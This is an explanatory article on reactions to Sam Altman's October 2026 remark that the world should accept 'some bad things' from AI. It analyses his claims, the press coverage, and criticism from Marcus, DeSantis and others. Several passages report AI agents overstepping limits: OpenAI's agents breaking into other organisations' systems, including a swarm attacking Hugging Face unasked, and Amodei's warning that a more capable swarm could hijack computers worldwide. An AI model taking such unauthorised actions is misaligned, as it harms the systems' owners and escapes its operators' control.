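# Reactions to Sam Altman's October 2026 remark that the world should accept "some bad things" from AI

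## What Altman said, and which risks he refused to accept

On 4 October 2026 Politico published an interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of artificial intelligence. He made an exception for catastrophic risk, giving the example of a serious loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Outlets in several countries repeated the "bad things" remark over the following days. Critics mocked it online, and writers on business and personal finance asked who would pay for the scams he was prepared to tolerate.

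Brendan Bordelon, Politico's senior technology reporter, interviewed Altman for Decoded, a daily technology newsletter and podcast that launched on 5 October. Bordelon asked how OpenAI's thinking on AI rules differed from that of Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has long argued for regulation. Altman replied, "I think there's a lot of daylight," and then made the remark about accepting "some bad things" (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world should accept 'some bad things'*).

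The remark began as an answer about a competitor. TechSpot's *Sam Altman says the world should accept some "bad things" happening* (2026) gives a fuller wording with a slightly wider contrast, in which Altman set OpenAI apart from "some of the stricter AI safety people". Many outlets quoted only the second half of that sentence, which made the remark read like a doctrine he had come to announce. In the full sentence, he is placing OpenAI on a scale from people who would restrict AI heavily to people who would hardly restrict it at all. This context counts only somewhat in his favour, because he went on to explain the position at length and plainly meant it.

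### Four claims in one answer

Altman made four claims in his answer, and a person could accept some of them without the others. The key words come from a long passage of Politico's report quoted in *Sam Altman* (2026), a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot.

1. Some harm is acceptable. The world "should accept some bad things happening", and Altman named two things it gets in return: the benefits of the technology, and "people having the agency", which is to say the power to decide for themselves what to do with it.
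2. A guarantee against harm would cost too much. "I wouldn't take a trade", he said, that promised no major hacks, no misuse and "zero scams".
3. People will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI.
4. Catastrophic risk is not acceptable. He ruled out "the really catastrophic risks", including "a serious loss of control to AI".

Altman said he refused the trade because of his estimate of how the good and the bad compare. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "orders of magnitude" implies a ratio of at least roughly a hundred to one. The estimate is a forecast of what he thinks people will do with the technology over its whole future, and it depends heavily on what one counts.

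Agency is a separate reason for wide access, and it would still apply if Altman's forecast proved too optimistic. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), which quotes the podcast most fully, reports Altman saying that tight restriction is itself "a way that this can go horribly wrong", because it would shut people out of power and control over the future that they ought to have. On this view wide access is good in itself, so showing that scams do more harm than Altman supposes would not by itself answer him. But the argument from agency applies to people who choose to use AI. It is much weaker for victims of AI-enabled scams, frauds in which AI writes the messages, clones a voice or face, or finds and approaches the target, because they made no such choice.

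Altman would not accept catastrophic risks, however large the benefits. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports the nearest thing to a rule for telling the two kinds of risk apart. Altman said, "Accept bounded risks, accept risks that we understand", and rejected catastrophic ones. By that rule, a risk is acceptable if its possible harm is limited and people understand it.

Most of the harms Altman would accept pass both tests fairly easily. They are cases of misuse, in which a person does harm on purpose with the help of AI, and societies have long dealt with fraud and hacking. Loss of control fails both tests. Other cases are harder to place. Altman listed a "major hack" among the harms he would not do everything possible to rule out, but it is not obvious that such attacks stay bounded when AI is involved. He also did not say where he would put small-scale damage that an AI agent (a system that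 uses software itself to carry out a task over many steps) does without being told to. This had already happened that summer, when OpenAI's own agents broke into other organisations' systems.

The list supports only limited conclusions, though, because someone can reject what it would take to guarantee zero major hacks and still spend a great deal to prevent them.

### The alternative he rejected

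Altman said some people think AI will become so powerful and dangerous that "a single lab in San Francisco should have it", prevent anything bad from happening and work out how to "dole out the benefits". He said he understood them but disagreed. In the passage Slashdot quotes, he calls this "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Politico contrasts it with what he calls the "lighter-touch regulatory stance", the limited rules that OpenAI favours.

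Altman did not say that Anthropic held this view, but most listeners would have made the connection, because he was answering a question about Anthropic and the company, like OpenAI, has its headquarters in San Francisco. Politico made the connection explicitly, noting that he was echoing a complaint about Anthropic from technology advisers close to President Donald Trump. They had accused it of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to favor itself over its competitors.

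An Anthropic spokesperson replied to Politico that the company's proposed rules apply only to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*).

Amodei published the proposal in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would require testing of all models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would examine each one for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or deter a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favouritism. Amodei compares this to how the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. Companies would also have to secure their models against theft and report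 safety incidents promptly.

None of this would give a single laboratory control of the technology, so if Altman was describing what Anthropic has asked for, he described it poorly.

Altman's worry is more persuasive if it is about who ends up holding the strongest models. Rules that apply only to frontier companies could still concentrate control of those models, because a company with billions in revenue can bear testing, audits and the risk of a blocked release more easily than a new entrant can. The number of frontier companies could shrink without anyone intending it. Anthropic's reply answers the fear that ordinary developers would need permission to work, but it does less to address this concentration. Still, Altman argued against one company doling out benefits, which is far more extreme than a tendency toward fewer companies.

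The practical gap between the two companies was also smaller than "a lot of daylight" suggests. In August OpenAI had backed a California law that requires AI companies to publish a safety framework and a plan for catastrophic risks, and to report any loss of control of a model. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI also asked for the law to cover the monitoring of models during development. Its lobbyists had endorsed a bipartisan House proposal to place outside safety evaluators inside the top companies. The main remaining difference was that Amodei wanted government to have the power to stop a release, which the measures OpenAI had endorsed did not obviously include.

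Altman and Amodei may have one real disagreement, over cyberattacks. Amodei lists them among his four grounds for blocking a model, while Altman put major hacks among the things that would require too great a sacrifice to prevent completely. Both positions can hold, since a regulator could block the worst models and still leave plenty of hacking, but the two men start from different ideas of how bad a hack can get.

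### The month before the interview

Bordelon's question came after several weeks in which the two chief executives had been moving closer together. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, a length that Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026) takes from the New York Times, days after an Anthropic employee had resigned over the safety of the technology. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, which could outrun anyone's ability to understand the results. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, although nobody had asked them to. The damage was minor. Amodei's worry was that within six to twelve months an equally misguided but more capable swarm might take over the whole internet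 with a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. (Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, led with the near end of that range.)

The essay proposes three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that somebody independent can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this at once. Amodei's precedent is the bank supervisor who works inside the bank.
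- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify it.

Amodei distinguished pacing from halting. Companies would keep training models but take the time to make them safe before moving further. He estimated that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong.

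Altman backed the call the same day and, Stanciuc writes, said OpenAI would also give outside testers the same access as its staff. That left little apparent difference between the companies on how fast frontier AI should advance. If Altman wanted to show a difference, he had to discuss ordinary harms and who gets to use the technology, which are the subjects he chose.

The other event was an accord at the White House on 29 September. Trump had called in technology executives, among them Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI. Altman was absent; he gave a keynote at an OpenAI event in San Francisco that day, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the company. Forster (2026), in *AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation*, reports that the agreement was voluntary and left the companies to police themselves. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says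 the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*, describes it as only "morally binding", with provisions for independent assessment and internal controls, and calls it toothless. Congress had passed no law on AI, and Americans heard Altman's remark five days after the government had chosen to rely on the companies' word.

### From expecting harm to asking people to accept it

Altman had been predicting harm for at least a year. In October 2025 he said on the podcast of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology" (Çıtak, 2025, *Sam Altman*, Dataconomy). OpenAI had just released Sora 2, an app that generates realistic video, and people were already using it to make fake footage of public figures, including Altman, committing crimes. He defended the release, arguing that society and AI have to "co-evolve". If people meet the technology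 early and in small steps, he said, they can develop norms and safeguards before it grows more powerful. He thought most regulation "probably has a lot of downside", but he made an exception for "very careful safety testing" of models far beyond human ability.

Nearly all of the 2026 position is already there: harm will come, society will learn to cope, rules should be few, and the most extreme systems should be treated separately. Axios' *Sam Altman on the promise and peril of AI* records that the following month, in a public conversation with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, he said that AI "could go really wrong" and that he hoped there would be far more good AI to counteract the bad. By October 2026, he had turned that hope into a forecast that included a ratio.

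By autumn 2026, Altman had become more emphatic about catastrophic risk. About a month before the Politico interview, he told Axios that the industry was "sailing in unknown waters" and that progress on safety would probably determine its pace from then on (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*). He told Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, that no gamble with humanity was acceptable and that he would stand up to investors if he had to pause or stop development. According to Sunil, he also called it unacceptable to run a 10% chance that AI kills people before the end of the decade, and said OpenAI had never taken such a risk and never would. Shontell reports that Amodei estimates the probability of doom at 10% to 25% and Musk at 10% to 20%, so two of Altman's chief competitors think the danger is already at or above the level he called unacceptable,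 though the comparison is rough because their estimates, as Shontell gives them, have no end date. Altman did not say how much lower a risk would have to be.

The exception Altman made on 4 October was therefore not new, and that part of his remark was not a retreat from his September warnings. "Unknown waters" is hard to reconcile with a willingness to accept "risks that we understand", unless the unknowns are confined to the risks he excludes, as he may well believe.

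In 2025 Altman *expected* bad things, but in 2026 he said the world *should accept* them. A sentence from the same interview shows how he got from one to the other. He told Bordelon, in TechSpot's wording, that the lighter-touch stance "comes with an accepting of the fact" that bad things will happen "as society figures out the resilience". Accepting a fact only means admitting that it is true, as anyone who thinks about banking has to admit that there will be fraud. That takes only a forecast. Accepting fraud in exchange for something means putting up with it because the exchange is worth it, and this requires a reason why the harm could not be reduced without giving up too much.

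Altman compared the present course with a world of zero hacks and zero scams, which he thinks would require severe limits on access. He is probably right about that. But most proposals for regulation, including Amodei's, fall between the two, and a rule that prevented half of all AI-enabled scams while leaving nearly everyone free to use AI would easily pass his own test. In his defense, OpenAI had backed several intermediate measures that year, so he evidently did not think the only choices were doing nothing and forbidding everything. In this remark, he did not say which further measures he would refuse, or how much fraud he would accept to avoid them.

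## How news outlets in the United States and abroad reported the remark

Politico published its report online on Sunday 4 October, and at least ten other outlets covered the remark within a day. Nearly all of them quoted Altman accurately. Most of the inaccuracies were in the headlines, and some were in the reporters' own accounts of what he meant.

### The first day

*Altman* (Malmén, 2026), a three-paragraph item on the Swedish news site Omni, summarised the interview at 23:51 Swedish time on Sunday. Malmén reported Altman's view that the world has to accept that "some bad things happen" because the advantages of AI outweigh the drawbacks, and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic differ on this point. Below the item, Omni linked to three other stories. The first was Politico's own, with a note that Altman had moved some way towards Anthropic's more cautious position. In the second, from the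 Financial Times, a source saw no chance that Altman planned to slow down. The third, from the Atlantic, was about a safety official who had resigned and called the current direction unacceptable. Malmén did not voice the serious doubts about Altman's caution that readers would have found through these links.

SiliconANGLE, an American trade site for business technology, published its report next, at 22:45 Eastern time. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, began with Altman's view that people should take the security risks of AI seriously before turning to the bad things. The article was largely sympathetic to Altman. It said he was "not arguing for a free-for-all" and that he supported tough regulation in some areas but worried that excessive rules would keep people from the most beneficial tools.

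Forster's report for the Daily Beast, an American news site that covers Trump closely, went up just before midnight Eastern time under the headline "AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation". Forster added a lot about Altman's standing with the president, including a private meeting at the Republican midterm convention in Dallas in September and a place at the White House state dinner for Xi Jinping. Forster also gave Altman's estimated fortune, $3.3 billion. The report ends with Trump calling people who raise safety concerns "Traitors" and declaring that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. A photo caption adds that Trump, "like Altman", had pushed for a lighter touch. The comparison is weak, because Altman had by then backed a state safety law and outside evaluators, while Trump saw no need for any guardrail beyond the president.

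On Monday morning Stanciuc covered the interview for The Next Web, a technology site founded in Amsterdam. Stanciuc included Anthropic's reply and mentioned that OpenAI was one of four AI companies due to testify under oath that day at a New York City Council hearing on AI safety. In Israel, the news portal Walla published *סם אלטמן מודה* (2026), under a headline that means "this is the price we'll have to pay for the AI revolution". According to the summary beneath the headline, the story explains which risks Altman considers acceptable and where he draws the line.

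Three American sites followed with reports around midday New York time. Slashdot used the remark as its headline and relayed Politico's account without comment. Tangermann, at the technology site Futurism, wrote that the world would have to "suffer". Sunil's report in the American Bazaar, which serves Indian American readers, was the most balanced of the three.

Sunil quoted two outside critics: Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, and Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University who has long been sceptical of the AI industry. Sunil also included more worried statements that Altman had made elsewhere. Altman had said that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, and that he got nervous when he heard of people who thought they had solved it well enough to continue training. In Vanity Fair, he had warned of "a coming tidal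 wave of cybersecurity problems" from rival open-source models and suggested that OpenAI could help its customers defend themselves. Altman was thus declining to promise a world without major hacks while his company stood to sell protection against them, though that does not make him wrong about the hacks.

In the afternoon, Fox Business published *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026), which presented the remark as a dispute between two rival companies. Less than an hour later, at 3:55 p.m., Fortune published a report by Quiroz-Gutierrez that opened with OpenAI's "controversy-filled summer" of unauthorised hacks and discussed the remark alongside the White House pact. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Fortune's request for comment.

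Fortune also described the comments as a "tone shift", according to Sunil, because Altman had sounded more cautious in a recent interview with its own Alyson Shontell. The tone had shifted, but the two statements are compatible because they concern different risks. Altman had told Shontell that he would not run a 10% risk of AI killing people, and he refused to promise Politico that there would be no scams.

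### The rest of the week and after

TechSpot, an American computer-hardware site, covered the remark on Tuesday 6 October and was openly scornful of Altman. On Thursday, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future* put the remark in its headline, with the line "Wait, how bad?" underneath. Tom's Guide reviews phones and mattresses for a general audience, and its story opens gently, saying that AI is a powerful tool but raises concerns, including AI "going rogue" and the environmental cost of data centres. "How bad?" is a joke, but it is also the right question, and Altman tried to answer it by distinguishing bounded risks from catastrophic ones.

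Creative Loafing Tampa's *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman* (2026), a News Service of Florida report that ran on 12 October, focuses on Governor DeSantis's criticism of the remark. It treats the remark as an episode in Florida politics and contrasts DeSantis's worries about AI with President Trump's position. Sunil had already quoted DeSantis's objection on 5 October, within a day of the interview.

The table sets the reports side by side, with the Swedish and Hebrew headlines in translation. A dash marks a point not established.

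| Date | Outlet | Country | Headline wording | Exception for catastrophic risk | Does the outlet pass judgement? | Outside critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Oct | Omni, Malmén | Sweden | "We have to accept that bad things happen" | Not in its three paragraphs | No | None |
| 4 Oct | SiliconANGLE, Wheatley | US | "people need to accept 'some bad things' are going to happen" | Mid-article | No | — |
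| 4 Oct | Daily Beast, Forster | US | "Terrifying Proclamation" | After the main quotations | Yes: "terrifying", "chilling" | None |
| 5 Oct | The Next Web, Stanciuc | Netherlands | "should accept some harm from AI" | Just after the remark | No | None, but has Anthropic's reply |
| 5 Oct | Walla | Israel | "this is the price we'll have to pay" | Summary promises a "red line" | Mildly: "admits" | — |
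| 5 Oct | Slashdot | US | "The World Should Accept Some Bad Things Happening" | In the passage quoted from Politico | No | — |
| 5 Oct | Futurism, Tangermann | US | "Suffer for the Glories of AI" | — | Yes: "throw humanity under the bus" | — |
| 5 Oct | American Bazaar, Sunil | US | "should accept 'some bad things' in exchange for AI benefits" | Summary and mid-article | No | DeSantis, Marcus |
| 5 Oct | Fox Business, Revell | US | "AI benefits justify accepting some risks" | — | Not in the headline | — |
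| 5 Oct | Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez | US | "has to accept some 'bad things' happening with AI" | Summary and closing lines | No | None on the remark |
| 6 Oct | TechSpot | US | "should accept some 'bad things' happening because of AI" | Late, after a list of harms | Yes: "Facepalm" | Marcus |
| 8 Oct | Tom's Guide | US | "the world should accept some bad things happening" | — | Lightly: "Wait, how bad?" | — |
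| 12 Oct | Creative Loafing Tampa | US | "DeSantis blasts Sam Altman" | — | — | DeSantis |

### How the headlines changed his words

Altman said the world "should" accept some bad things. Omni, SiliconANGLE and Fortune wrote in their headlines that people *have to* or *need to* accept them. Fortune's web page also has a second version of the headline, for browsers, that says the world "must".

Replacing "should" with "has to" changes the meaning of Altman's remark, though the change looks trivial and probably came from a wish for a punchier verb. "Should" is a claim about what is right, which a listener can dispute, while "has to" suggests that nobody has a choice. The new wording makes Altman sound more high-handed and hides that he had moved since 2025 from expecting harm to asking people to accept it.

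Some headlines also left out the benefits the world would get in return. Slashdot, the American Bazaar and Fox Business mentioned them, but Omni, Fortune and Tom's Guide did not. TechSpot described the bad things as happening "because of AI", which gives their cause but not the reason to accept them. A reader who sees only "accept bad things" may well conclude that Altman is callous or foolish.

Fox Business erred in the other direction. Its phrase "accepting some risks" is milder than the remark, because a risk is something that may happen, and Altman had said that hacks and scams *will* happen and that he would not make the sacrifices needed to rule them out. He did, however, use the word "risks" himself elsewhere in the interview. The browser version of the headline is confusing. It says the benefits justify "accepting risks to public access", as if public access were in danger, when Altman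 was defending it.

Revell's summary, which ran with one of the gentlest headlines of the week, has a worse problem. It makes one of the week's clearest factual mistakes by describing Altman as "pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower AI development". He had backed that call three weeks earlier, as both Wheatley and Stanciuc reported.

### The Next Web's quotation marks

Stanciuc's headline, "Sam Altman tells Politico the world 'should accept some harm from AI'", presents the inner phrase as a direct quotation. In the article itself, Altman is quoted as saying "should accept some bad things happening", and he gives the technology's benefits as the reason.

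The headline's first three words match the quotation exactly, but the rest differs in three ways. It replaces "bad things happening" with "harm", which is a fair synonym and arguably a more honest word, since "bad things" is vague. It says the harm comes "from AI", whereas Altman's main examples were hacks, scams and misuse, which people commit with AI's help. It also leaves out the benefits, although Stanciuc's first sentence reports Altman's view that the gains are worth some harm.

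The headline puts quotation marks around a sentence Altman did not say, so anyone who shared the headline alone would have spread a false quotation. Removing the marks would have easily avoided this small error and left a reasonable paraphrase.

Stanciuc told readers in the second paragraph that The Next Web had not seen the full interview. Few news sites disclose this, and it matters here because the written report and the podcast contained some different material. Quiroz-Gutierrez, who drew on the podcast later that day, could quote Altman's rule about bounded risks, while Stanciuc's account includes only the exception to it. It is odd that Stanciuc's article also put invented words in quotation marks above the disclosure.

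### The Swedish and Hebrew versions

The wording also changed in translation. Omni's headline, *Vi får acceptera att dåliga saker händer*, omits "some", so it could mean bad things in general. Malmén's first sentence restores the word, and most readers would have reached that sentence within seconds.

Malmén's translation of a later line matters more. In English, Altman said he understood, but rejected, the view that AI will become so dangerous that a single laboratory should have it. In the Swedish, he says he does not agree that the technology *is* so powerful and dangerous that a single laboratory should have it. This omits his statement that he understood the view and changes the future tense to the present. A Swedish reader could easily think he was denying that AI is especially dangerous, when he was rejecting one proposal for dealing with the danger.

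Walla's summary quotes Altman as saying that the world needs to accept that bad things will happen "because of artificial intelligence". This also drops "some" and, as TechSpot did in English, names AI as the cause instead of mentioning the benefits. The headline uses the word "admits", which suggests a confession, but Altman was defending a policy he believes in. Unlike most English-language outlets, though, Walla told readers before the article began that some risks lay beyond his red line. This is the most important point, and Walla served its readers better on it than several outlets that quoted him exactly.

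### Whether the hostile versions were fair

The articles quote the remark accurately in their body text. Forster, Stanciuc, Tangermann, Sunil, Quiroz-Gutierrez and TechSpot all give the central sentence in the same words. The longer quotations differ slightly, but not in meaning. Quiroz-Gutierrez keeps Altman's "kind of" and "like", which Wheatley and Forster leave out, and Forster has "an acceptance of the fact" where Sunil and TechSpot have "an accepting". Any unfairness to Altman would lie in the emphasis and paraphrasing.

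None of the thirteen headlines mentions the exception for catastrophic risk. This is not a serious fault, because a headline has room for one idea and the remark was the newsworthy one. How soon readers learn of the exception matters more. Fortune and the American Bazaar included it in the summaries that appear when people share or search for the story, and Stanciuc put it one sentence after Altman's refusal to trade AI's benefits for a promise of no hacks. Forster quoted Altman on the exception, but only after the main quotations and a mention of Altman's wealth.

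Forster's report is therefore fair to Altman except in its adjectives. "Terrifying" and "chilling" are opinions, but the news story uses them in the reporter's own voice and names nobody who was terrified. "Terrifying" may also be partly habit. The same page links to another Daily Beast story, about insiders who had issued a "Terrifying Warning to All Humanity", so the outlet apparently applies the word both to people who warn about AI and to people who tell everyone to put up with it. The word is a poor description of a statement about scams that also ruled out catastrophe. One could reasonably find it frightening that the head of OpenAI would not do everything possible to prevent a major hack, but it would have been better to quote a security expert saying so than to put that opinion in the headline.

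Tangermann is more hostile, but the headline is less likely to mislead, because "the Glories of AI" is plainly sarcastic and Altman's actual words appear directly below it. The word "suffer" is partly accurate, since a person who loses their savings to a scam does suffer. The headline exaggerates by making the whole world suffer, though Altman invited this by asking "the world" to accept some bad things.

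Tangermann's article does misrepresent Altman in a later paraphrase. Tangermann writes that Altman "argued" for effectively giving the industry a pass while its models break into government systems, but Altman did not argue for that. A reader may think his position would lead there, but that is an inference, which the writer should defend and make easy to distinguish from what Altman said.

TechSpot made the most serious mistake. Its headline gives Altman's remark nearly word for word, and the article quotes the longest version. But the first paragraph, labeled "Facepalm", gives "the potential end of humanity" as an example of the bad things that AI may bring, and then says Altman suggests we "just accept that they're going to happen". Altman had said the opposite about the end of humanity. The article reports this exception many paragraphs later, so TechSpot knew about it. A reader who stopped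 after the first paragraph would have believed that the head of OpenAI was content to risk everyone's life, and the accurate headline would have seemed to confirm it.

Tone was thus a poor guide to accuracy. The Daily Beast had the most alarming headline but reported the exception correctly, while Fox Business sounded calm but got the dispute with Anthropic wrong. The hostile outlets were entitled to dislike the bargain, but they were unfair when they blurred the distinction between harms Altman would tolerate and harms he would not, which was half of what he said.

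### Criticism from outside the newsroom

DeSantis objected instead to who would decide. According to Sunil, he said "no dice" to the idea that "a handful of tech oligarchs get to make that decision" for everybody. Someone could agree with him and still think that AI does far more good than harm.

DeSantis's objection is better than its phrasing suggests. When OpenAI releases a model, the company chooses how much fraud and hacking to risk, and the people who may be defrauded have no say in that choice. DeSantis was also pursuing an alternative. The week before, Florida had asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. But the lawsuit also gave him an interest in making Altman look reckless.

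Altman could reply that he had been making much the same complaint about a single laboratory, and that telling the world what it should accept is an attempt to persuade, which leaves the world free to refuse. This reply works against the charge of arrogance but less well against the charge about power, because until a court or legislature steps in, companies like his set the terms whether or not the public is persuaded. Both men thought too few people were deciding, but Altman wanted to give more people the technology, while Florida wanted someone outside the company to have a say over what it builds.

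On 6 October, the New Republic, an American political magazine, published a criticism of the coverage itself. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character, because the public is then not discussing how to regulate their companies.

The reporting of the remark gives her some support. On the Monday when most of these stories appeared, OpenAI was due to testify under oath in New York about AI safety. The public would ordinarily learn more from sworn answers to elected officials than from a chief executive's philosophy. Stanciuc gave the hearing one sentence at the end, while Forster, Sunil and Quiroz-Gutierrez covered the podcast but didn't mention the hearing.

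But Altman's opinion here was about regulation, and Quiroz-Gutierrez used it to introduce the California law, the White House pact and Amodei's proposed regulator. A reader who started with Altman's feelings could learn what the main policy choices were. Aronoff's criticism applies more strongly to the stories that covered only how shocking Altman sounded.

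## Gary Marcus and the ridicule on social media

Gary Marcus responded to Altman on X on 4 October, the day the interview appeared. In the post, which TechSpot quotes, Marcus wrote that Altman was "saying the quiet part out loud" and put Altman's message in his own words as "suck it up, so you can make us rich and powerful."

Altman had said nothing about getting rich, so Marcus was guessing at a motive and presenting the guess as a paraphrase. Altman had openly said a year earlier that he expected "really bad stuff", so the only part that could count as unspoken was who would profit.

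The joke contains an argument. Altman asks everyone to put up with hacks and scams, while the gains from a lightly regulated AI industry go first to the people who own and run it, so he stands to gain from the bargain he recommends. One could conclude that his judgement is unreliable or that the bargain is unfair. These complaints need different evidence, and the one-line post was too short to specify which was meant.

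In 2023 Marcus and Altman sat side by side at a Senate hearing and both urged politicians to consider regulation, according to The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025). But they had also clashed over Marcus's long-held view that deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would run into limits. Marcus wrote in Fortune (2025) that Altman had publicly ridiculed him for it with the line "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". By the autumn of 2026 Marcus was sharply critical of OpenAI, and his *OpenAI's Egregious Pattern of Misconduct* (2026) listed nine troubling things he had learned about the company in a week.

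Marcus was hardly a neutral judge, but he did have a policy in mind. The day after the post, he told Fox Business that AI would cause deaths and that neither self-regulation nor the White House's safety frameworks were enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He discussed the balance of good and harm in an essay on 24 October.

### Bunkers and fine dining

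Many of the other jokes were also about money. Two minutes after the story went up on Slashdot, a user called TheMiddleRoad posed as the owner of a Ferrari collection and a concrete bunker in New Zealand who thought everyone was overreacting. Another user, fluffernutter, offered a "translation for us plebs", in which ordinary people eat excrement so that Altman can "keep fine dining".

TheMiddleRoad's bunker joke is the better of the two because it adds that the speaker can afford to avoid the harm, while Fluffernutter's repeats Marcus's point that the speaker gains. The addition is especially relevant to fraud, since a scam that ruins a pensioner would barely inconvenience a billionaire. It is less relevant to a major hack, which could hit OpenAI as easily as anyone else.

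Altman had also faced this charge before the October remark. After he appeared at an Indian Express event in February, Disconnect, a blog critical of the technology industry, accused him of a "self-serving vision" whose harms would fall on the most marginalised people. That criticism concerned the water that data centres use. The News International's *US politician slams Sam Altman over 'accept some bad things happening' remark* (2026) reported that politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, also criticised Altman after the October interview.

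### Consent, and comparisons with bombs and cars

A different complaint is that nobody asked the public. A month before the interview, Marcus (2026) wrote in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* that the leading laboratories were knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous "without public consent", and called for a boycott. DeSantis made the same objection with his "no dice".

A boycott suits this complaint only in part, because a fraudster can still ring people who have given up ChatGPT.

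Altman could fairly reply that no widely used technology has ever had everyone's consent. Cars, for example, came into use without the agreement of every pedestrian. But legislatures eventually required drivers to have licences and insurance, and manufacturers to meet safety standards. The comparison therefore supports accepting some harm under rules written by someone other than the manufacturer.

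Cars are also a milder comparison than those the industry's own leaders have made. In 2023 Altman signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and he later likened the effort to build superhuman AI to the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs (Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* recounts both). He would say that those comparisons concern catastrophic risk, which he excluded on 4 October. But people who have heard for three years that AI might resemble a bomb can't easily be expected to take "some bad things" to mean credit-card fraud.

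### Why people were already angry

Data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI models run on, caused much of the hostility. They use a great deal of electricity and often water, and their neighbours worry about bills and noise. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, almost as much as in all of 2025, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Fumbled at Communicating AI Benefits*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Clearly, people hate data centers’*, adds that local officials had proposed more than 120 moratoriums in 38 states by July.

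Osmonbekov also cites a Gallup poll from May in which seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, and 48% of all respondents were strongly opposed. Yet only 8% of the opponents lived near one. Most of them cannot have been reacting to noise from a nearby site, so they were probably objecting to something larger. Tangermann (2026), in *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman*, reports one possible reason, which is that protesters said the projects benefited a few wealthy people while driving up the cost of living for everyone else. Marcus's joke rests on the same complaint, which people were making seriously at planning disputes months before he posted it.

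Altman had also become a personal target. Tangermann writes that a man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at his house earlier in the year, and that gunfire struck it days later. *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes protesters gathering outside a G20 event in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in early September while Altman and other executives inside praised AI and called for more data centres.

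"Clearly, people hate data centers", Altman told Time in August, adding that people were "pretty negative on AI". That same month Windows Central published *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, whose headline also had him lamenting that he had made the technology seem "scary". The headline combined two separate passages from a podcast with David Senra into an apology he had not quite made. In one, Altman said he had been wrong about how fast AI would disrupt the economy, because people and companies keep doing what they did before. The word "scary" came from the other, about "a lot of the people building AI", who, he said, talk of a 25% chance of destroying the world and race ahead anyway.

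Altman complained that the field had explained AI's benefits badly. Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026) also reports him saying that some public scepticism of rapid change is probably healthy. He mostly left out his own part in the frightening talk about AI, though he had signed the extinction statement. The Deccan Chronicle quotes him in comments closer to his critics' view, saying that people "rightly get afraid" when they suspect AI leaders do not want them to have more power. Six weeks later he told people to accept "some bad things" from AI, and many responded with the suspicion he had predicted.

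### Was it a backlash?

Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) described critics' "horror", and TechSpot reported that "a lot of people" were displeased. The few available counts are small. TechSpot's story showed one comment and 12 likes and shares, and Slashdot's thread had ten comments while the story was still the newest on the page. Neither count shows how many people saw Marcus's post, which had far more potential readers. Marcus said that one September post, in which an Anthropic employee said AI might kill everyone, had over 28 million views.

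Posts like these show that an objection exists and how people phrase it, but not how many people share it. Even ten thousand hostile replies wouldn't show that, because annoyed people are more likely to post than indifferent ones. A journalist looking for a reaction will also naturally pick the sharpest line.

Polls based on random samples are much better for this purpose. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five such polls from 2026, because the online world is "far from representative", and finds more negative than positive views in every one. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) describe two of the five in more detail. Two further polls asked directly how AI's benefits compare with its risks or costs. One is an NBC News survey reported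 by The Washington Times (2026), and the other is Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
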